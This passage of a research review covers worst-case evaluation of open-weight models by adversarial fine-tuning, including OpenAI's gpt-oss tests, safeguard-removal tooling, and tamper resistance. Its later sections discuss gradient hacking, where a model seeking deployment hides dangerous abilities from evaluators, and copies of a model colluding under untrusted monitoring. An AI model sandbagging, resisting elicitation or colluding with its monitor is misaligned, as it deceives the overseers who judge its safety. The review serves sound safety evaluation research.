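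Another weakness of test models, as Redwood Research points out, is that they can show only whether elicitation recovers a level of performance that someone has already observed, so they can't be used to test for an ability that no one has managed to bring out.

The record of past defenses is a rough guide to how large the margin for human attackers should be. TAR's best re-tested scores were at least 25 points above its reported average, so a five-point margin on a new defense would have little support. A smaller margin becomes more reasonable if outside teams with different methods have attacked the defense for months and the maximum score has stopped rising.

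The evaluator should state the result as a conditional claim, such as "With up to 1,000 GPU-hours, 500 training runs and methods public in December 2026, we expect no attacker to exceed 60% on WMDP-Bio." The report should also list the attacks that the evaluator left out, so that readers can decide whether the margin is large enough. Casper and colleagues say that researchers have mostly tested tamper resistance with fine-tuning, and have not yet studied pruning, quantization (storing weights with fewer digits), model merging or distillation (training another model on this one's outputs) as attacks on tamper-resistant models.

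### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most detailed public example of such an evaluation is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss in August 2025. After RL had reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero, Wallace and colleagues trained it in specific dangerous capabilities, using the system OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models.

For biology, the training data combined public and internal question sets, web-browsing tasks, and laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another OpenAI model, o3. The team added the protocols because early experiments showed that the model was furthest below expert level at finding such errors. For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. The model had a terminal and a web browser, and the team blocked sites that contained solutions.

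The biology results depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in published protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a strong one | Below both |
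| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

A strong expert here means one at the 80th percentile. o3 did better than the fine-tuned gpt-oss on every biology test except the multiple-choice one, where gpt-oss scored one point higher. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The comparison with o3 therefore largely took the place of a numerical margin.

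Fine-tuning on hacking challenges hardly helped. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts it three points below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help.

Wallace and colleagues give good reasons to think that this was not just a faulty run. The original model never refused these tasks, so there was no refusal to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time poorly, had trouble with tools and gave up too early, and it had already been trained extensively to correct these general weaknesses. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning and two ways of choosing the best of several attempts, and none added more than four points.

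More attempts could still raise the hacking score. Extrapolating from their results, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges given 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune these competitors, so their scores understate the worst case. Equal treatment would probably have helped the competitors, which makes the conclusion that gpt-oss added little new danger more cautious. The comparison does not show that the absolute danger is low. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small advances could add up to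 a dangerous model without any single release looking significant.

They also list gaps in their attack, including small training sets, simple software around the model, and no further pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The model card describes the biology tests as an attempt to reach the model's upper limit, but says its capture-the-flag scores are probably lower bounds. The search was thorough for its time, but strictly speaking, both sets of scores are lower bounds.

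### What outside reviewers could check

METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the review before it was published. The scope was narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the one OpenAI had assumed.

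METR made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. Several of them correspond to steps in the procedure above. METR asked OpenAI to define the attacker's resources, to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by inability, and to train on data closer to ProtocolQA. It also asked for extra checks on that test, an earlier version of which had overestimated performance. OpenAI partly declined another reviewer recommendation, to apply best-of-several sampling to every evaluation, because it expected little further gain.

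An upper limit on a model's abilities supports a release decision only if it lies below some threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for the High level in biology, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders could judge how well OpenAI had estimated the model's abilities, but not how close the result was to the level at which OpenAI would have acted.

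### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Few evaluators have OpenAI's resources. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research group FAR.AI, provides free software for a smaller version of the test. The software removes a model's safeguards either by fine-tuning, with an automatic search over settings, or by removing the refusal direction. It then compares the model before and after.

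The main measure multiplies two numbers:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{WMDP accuracy} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

The compliance rate is the share of open-ended dangerous requests that the model answers. The model's score is this rate multiplied by its accuracy on WMDP questions, and the safety gap is the increase in the score when the safeguards are removed. Suppose a model answers 70% of WMDP questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its score is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95% and leaves its knowledge unchanged, the score becomes 0.665, so the gap is 0.63.

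Dombrowski and colleagues measured this gap in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The gap widened with model size, probably because larger models contain more knowledge and their refusals are just as easy to remove.

The measure works less well for a model with a knowledge defense. The standard attack uses 51 harmful requests on subjects ranging from market manipulation to weapons, which is enough to change whether a model refuses but may not restore suppressed biology knowledge. A model that guesses on every WMDP question would still show a gap of about 0.23 if its compliance rose from 5% to 95%, and a model with well-hidden knowledge could show the same gap. Users can supply other training data and should do so for a defended model. They should also report accuracy and compliance separately, because a change in the product of the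 two could come from either one.

### Current reporting practice

Public reports of these tests are rare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. They checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025. The developers of six families mentioned selecting training data for safety, only gpt-oss's developer mentioned tampering tests, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues also found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their models with the safeguards removed.

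Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may run tests it doesn't publish. Their survey of documents also stops in October 2025, so it is weak evidence about what newer model cards contain.

Expectations have since become stricter. In their 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step" for open-weight release. The framework has some authority because Z.AI, one of the two organizations that wrote it, releases open-weight models. They also recommend running new tests whenever a developer materially changes the training data, training methods or tools, and reporting wider uncertainty for open-weight models because their safeguards may not last.

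They describe Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of caution. Z.AI first had selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered access through an online service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In describing these steps, they do not say whether anyone fine-tuned the model to look for hidden abilities.

Simulated tampering gives a lower bound, so the framework is too optimistic where Tse and colleagues write that it gives "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary tests. Tampering usually gives a higher and more cautious score than those tests do, but on a model with a strong defense that score could still be far too low.

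### Access to the undefended checkpoint

The developer could remove much of this uncertainty by giving evaluators a copy of the model from just before it added the defense. Evaluators could then measure the ability directly. If the defense only hides or removes knowledge, an attacker who completely undoes it gets back roughly the undefended model. The attacker could still teach that model more, so evaluators would have to fine-tune their copy too, but no defense would distort the result.

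The undefended copy also shows how much of the lost ability an attack has recovered. In TAR's biosecurity tests, the undefended model scored 70.5%, and the defended one scored 28.1% before any attack. Attacks raised the defended model's score to 35.2% on average, recovering 17% of the difference, while the best attack recovered 94%. An evaluator who saw only the 35.2% average could not have known whether any more of the lost ability could be recovered.

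The main objection is security, because the developer does not want to release the undefended checkpoint and every extra copy could leak. But evaluators may not need their own copy, since they could fine-tune the checkpoint on the developer's computers under supervision. The gpt-oss tests are a partial precedent, because SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, evaluated a maliciously fine-tuned version that OpenAI did not release. METR initially worked with a draft paper, descriptions of the data and transcripts from another fine-tuned model, which let it criticize the method but not run its own attacks. Tse and colleagues ask for audits with full access to the weights and internal states. That access would let evaluators attack the defended model properly, but it would not by itself give them the undefended version.

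A model with filtered pretraining data has no undefended checkpoint, and making one would mean training the model again. A similar model without the filter can serve as a rough substitute. Wallace and colleagues trained OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-oss in the same way not to refuse, then compared their biology scores. The two models had similar general ability, but gpt-oss was trained on only about half as much text from several biology datasets. Its biology scores were still in line with o4-mini's, so the reduction had little visible effect.

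If an undefended checkpoint exists, there is a strong case for giving evaluators supervised access to it, especially if the developer wants credit for a low score. Evaluators also need the defended model, because only attacks on that version can show how much time and money a misuser would need to overcome the defense. For a model that might underperform of its own accord, the undefended checkpoint matters more, because the defense may be the only thing preventing fine-tuning from revealing what the model can do.

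## Whether resistance can arise unintentionally

A model might resist fine-tuning even if its developer never added a defense. Ordinary training might produce weights that are hard to fine-tune. A model with goals of its own might also influence its training so that later attempts to reveal its abilities fail, which researchers call gradient hacking.

In either case, an ability that the weights contain but fine-tuning can't bring out would invalidate an upper limit. Most research on hard-to-train models measures something else, usually how well a model learns new material or how much it forgets.

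### Long pretraining and forgetting

Developers now pretrain models on far more text than researchers once recommended. An influential 2022 estimate put the most efficient use of computing power at about 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested whether such long training can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, and trained each to follow instructions, using whichever learning rate worked best. More pretraining always gave a better model before this fine-tuning, but afterward the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens did 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the one with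 2.3 trillion, and 2% worse on science questions. OLMo models with seven billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

To find the cause, the team pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. A simplified model with two square weight matrices of width $d$ shows why. It learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning the $n$th feature, of strength $\sigma_n$, lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$, but noise of variance $\gamma^2$ now has one more feature to disturb, which costs about $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. The loss after adding noise therefore changes by at least

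$$\sigma_n\,(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)$$

Once the remaining features are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, more pretraining makes the model worse after its weights are disturbed. Fine-tuning also disturbs the weights, and in the small models it did more damage after longer pretraining.

This is nearly the opposite of tamper resistance, because a change to the weights affects the model more rather than less. Most of the damage is to what the model already knew. The small models also showed some sign of poorer learning, eventually getting worse at two classification tasks they were being fine-tuned on, even at the best learning rate.

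Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the problem to how developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature $h$, each gradient descent step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The distance shrinks only if $h < 2/\eta$, so a lower learning rate lets the model settle where the loss curves more sharply. They find that models in these sharper regions forget more during fine-tuning, and they describe overtrained models as quicker both to learn new features and to lose old ones.

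An evaluator could still mistake a steep model for a defended one if fine-tuning at the usual learning rate damages it. A lower rate should prevent this. In tests on four models with one billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues found that lower rates preserved more general ability when the models fit the new data equally well.

### Loss of plasticity

Some networks become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrated this in networks trained on thousands of image-recognition tasks in sequence.

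In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for plasticity loss in language models of 5 to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, they trained a copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured the area under the copy's loss curve, which is larger when the model learns more slowly.

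All the models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly, and the smaller ones declined sooner. The 5-million-parameter model got worse from the first cycle on, while the 83-million-parameter model improved until the seventh. The team fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding table, and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. For one billion parameters, this gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, which is roughly where OLMo-1B began to degrade. For seven billion parameters, it gives about 9 trillion tokens.

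Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt switches between languages were not necessary for the decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for a cause inside the networks, such as growing weights or inactive units, but found no single measure that explained the decline.

The Vietnamese test measures new learning, so it doesn't show whether an ability already in the weights would become harder to recover. Results on Llama 3 suggest it would not, at least at current scales. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens are well past the predicted onset for a model of its size, yet Che and colleagues undid the suppression of its biology knowledge within 16 fine-tuning steps. The formula used to predict the onset may not hold for Llama 3, which is over 20 times larger than any model used to fit it. The measured effect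 was also so small that differences between the training languages often hid it.

If plasticity loss did become severe in large models, it would hinder human attackers as much as evaluators, so it really would reduce how far the models could be misused. But if a model were deliberately underperforming, plasticity loss would only make its hidden abilities harder to measure.

### Drift toward pretrained behavior

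*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tendency, which it calls elasticity, for fine-tuned models to return easily to the behavior they learned in pretraining. The models resist the developer's safety training, not an evaluator's attempt to undo it.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies to imitate the answers of later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Training later copies to imitate earlier ones gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The smallest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.227 against 0.323. The comparison is imperfect because the loss also depends on how predictable the imitated answers are.

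A second experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster. Safety also dropped faster at first in larger Qwen models (the sizes compared were 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in checkpoints of a small Llama model that had more pretraining.

Ji and colleagues explain this with an analogy to springs. When two springs in a row bear the same force, the stiffer one stretches less. In their theory, the amount of data plays the part of stiffness. If $|D_i|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta_i$ is how far further training moves the model away from it, then

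$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, a small disturbance should move the model about 10,000 times further from the safety data. The derivation treats all the data as one mixture and ignores the order of training, so it is better as an explanation of the direction than as a prediction of the size. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that individual training examples differ in how strongly they cause this reversion.

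Elasticity should help an evaluator when a model learned an ability in pretraining and much shorter training later suppressed it. It could hinder the evaluator if the model learned during pretraining to hide the ability, since Greenblatt and colleagues' small models were harder to unlock when they had been password-locked from the start.

### Side effects of post-training and unlearning

Ordinary post-training, in which developers turn a pretrained base model into an assistant, may also change how a model responds to tampering. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models and compared several assistants with their base models. After malicious attacks, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant had an average harmfulness of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base model. After the most successful attack on each, the assistant scored 0.85 and the base model 0.89. Qwen3 models of other sizes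 showed the same pattern, but all undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85, so the difference at that size was at most 0.03.

Llama 3 showed the reverse, with assistants that were usually more harmful after attack than the base models, especially at one billion parameters. They refused about as often as the base models but wrote better answers. The Qwen3 assistants refused more often than their base models and wrote worse answers to harmful requests. These results mix willingness with answer quality, so they don't show whether post-training made any hidden ability harder to recover. Larger models were no safer. A LoRA attack brought the harmfulness score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter version.

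Clearer evidence of accidental resistance comes from unlearning. In a study of convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues retrained versions of Llama 3.1 on hazardous biology and counted the steps needed to pass 60% on WMDP-Bio. The table shows averages over three runs. NPO, RMU and ELM are unlearning methods that do not simulate fine-tuning attacks.

| Model | Score before retraining | Result at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ | Steps to pass 60% at $5\times10^{-6}$ |
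|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 60.7% after 93 steps | 30 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% after 120 steps | 33 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 40 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% after 510 steps | 66 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 126 |

At the lower learning rate, the RMU and NPO models stayed below 60% for more than five times as many steps as the untouched model. Part of the delay is due to their lower starting scores, but the ELM model started even lower and recovered quickly. Raising the learning rate fivefold removed most of this resistance. An evaluator who used only the lower rate would have underestimated the capabilities of both models, even though their developers had not set out to block fine-tuning.

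### The argument that gradient hacking is hard

The post *Gradient hacking* introduced the idea of a model that deliberately acts so that gradient descent changes it in a particular way. For example, it suggests that a model could make itself perform badly whenever training alters its goal, so that training preserves the goal. SEAM gives a model a similar property by design, since training the model on harmful data damages its other abilities.

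*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* considers this threat to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In its scenario, an evaluator fine-tunes a model on some questions with known answers and tests it on the rest. The model has roughly human-level ability and a goal that gives it a reason to seek deployment. It knows that the evaluator will fine-tune it and that evidence of dangerous abilities would prevent deployment. To succeed, it must ensure that its weights still produce a low score after fine-tuning.

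Nobody has observed a model doing this, so the post uses research on tamper resistance as indirect evidence. The argument has four steps:

1. TAR trains a model's weights directly for resistance to fine-tuning, with full control over the data and the optimizer. Outsiders can still consistently undo it within several hundred steps.
2. Either no durably resistant weights exist, or they exist and TAR can't find them.
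3. A model has fewer options than a developer. It can act only through its internal activations and its outputs, while a developer can change those and the training process too.
4. If developers with more options fail, a model should also find the task hard.

The third step assumes that the model is not much more intelligent than the researchers. The researchers can also simulate fine-tuning, as TAR does, which the model cannot do.

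The argument is stronger in one respect than the post suggests, because TAR badly damaged the model's other abilities. A model trying to get deployed would have to avoid that damage by finding weights that both resist fine-tuning and perform well on everything the developer checks.

### Problems with the argument

TAR's failure is weak evidence on whether resistant weights exist. SpecDef blocked fine-tuning at every learning rate tested and left the outputs almost unchanged, though it had to add layers, which a model can't do to itself. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove more generally that models with identical outputs can behave very differently after the same single training step. The main uncertainty is whether a model could steer its own training toward such weights. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarizes a discussion whose participants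 tried to build an example by hand but found neither a convincing one nor a proof that none exists.

The comparison with TAR also sets the model too hard a task. Let $R_h$ be the set of weights that resist fine-tuning with settings $h$. A developer needs weights that resist every setting in the set $H$ that an attacker could afford, while the model only has to resist the evaluator's actual settings $h_0$:

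$$\bigcap_{h \in H} R_h \subseteq R_{h_0}$$

The set on the right can be much larger. For example, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the model defended with TAR stayed at about 31%, while the same training took the untouched model past 60%. An evaluator who used only this recipe and checked it on the untouched model would have found nothing wrong with it.

The model could exploit this only with advance information about the settings. An evaluator can keep them secret, choose them after training and search over a wide range. The wider the search, the closer the model's task comes to the one at which TAR failed. The argument is therefore much more reassuring about a thorough hyperparameter sweep than about a single run.

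The third step also has a gap, because developers could in principle do anything a model could, but they may not have tried it. Published defenses are a small sample of possible methods, and most apply only after pretraining. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* acknowledges that current tamper-resistance methods may be poor and that a model with its own goals might emerge earlier in training, when it would have longer to influence the weights.

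The post also names *Deep Ignorance* as an exception, since the study's filtered models resisted fine-tuning for far longer than TAR, but argues that deleting data is not a plausible way for a model to acquire goals of its own. A more direct answer is that a filtered model has little hidden knowledge to reveal, whereas a gradient-hacking model has to keep the ability and block access to it. Even the filtered model's resistance depended on the learning rate. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, the model reached only 48% after 510 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but passed 60% after about 126 steps at three times that rate.

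### Replies from commenters

One commenter on the post supports its conclusion with a conjecture that gradient descent approximates Bayesian learning. Suppose $g$ is the hypothesis that the model should answer well and $b$ that it should answer badly. After demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$, which together form the data $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(g \mid D)}{P(b \mid D)} = \log\frac{P(g)}{P(b)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, g)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, b)}$$

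Each good demonstration adds to the sum, so enough of them will outweigh any finite initial preference for $b$. The model can't prevent this because the evaluator chooses the demonstrations. The commenter presents this as an intuition rather than a proof.

The same commenter suggests that backdoors, behaviors that appear only in response to a particular trigger, may be an exception because training without the trigger may not remove them. Two hypotheses that differ only when the trigger is present predict the same demonstrations without it, so every term in the equation's sum is zero. This matters less for elicitation, where the evaluator trains and tests the model under the same conditions. Password-locked models have this kind of trigger, and fine-tuning often restored their abilities without the password.

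Another commenter doubts that training is reversible. Standard optimizers lose energy as they run, much like a cooling material, and a network might settle into a state that further training can't undo. For example, it isn't clear what training would make a small network lose the general rule for a type of arithmetic once the network has discovered it. But an evaluator can use any weights that show the hidden ability, and doesn't have to return the model to an earlier state.

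The argument applies only to supervised training with known correct answers. Jang and colleagues have shown that test models can be trained to resist reinforcement learning. One commenter thinks gradient hacking is extremely difficult during supervised fine-tuning, but suspects that earlier reinforcement learning might leave a model in a state where even supervised fine-tuning fails. The TAR evidence does not address that possibility.

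The supervised case still matters for some safety decisions. A comment on the post gives the example of untrusted monitoring, in which a developer uses a model it does not fully trust to monitor another model, often a copy of itself. If the monitor could recognize its own writing, the two copies might cooperate. The evaluator knows which model wrote each text, so supervised fine-tuning can test how well the monitor tells them apart. A published safety case for untrusted monitoring used such a test to set an upper limit on this ability, but had no argument to rule out gradient hacking.

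Redwood Research is more worried about ordinary failures of supervised fine-tuning. The method might need more examples than the evaluator has. Gradient descent might also fail to converge when training future models that repeatedly feed their internal state back into themselves. Such a model's capabilities could be hard to elicit even if it had no defense and no goal of its own.
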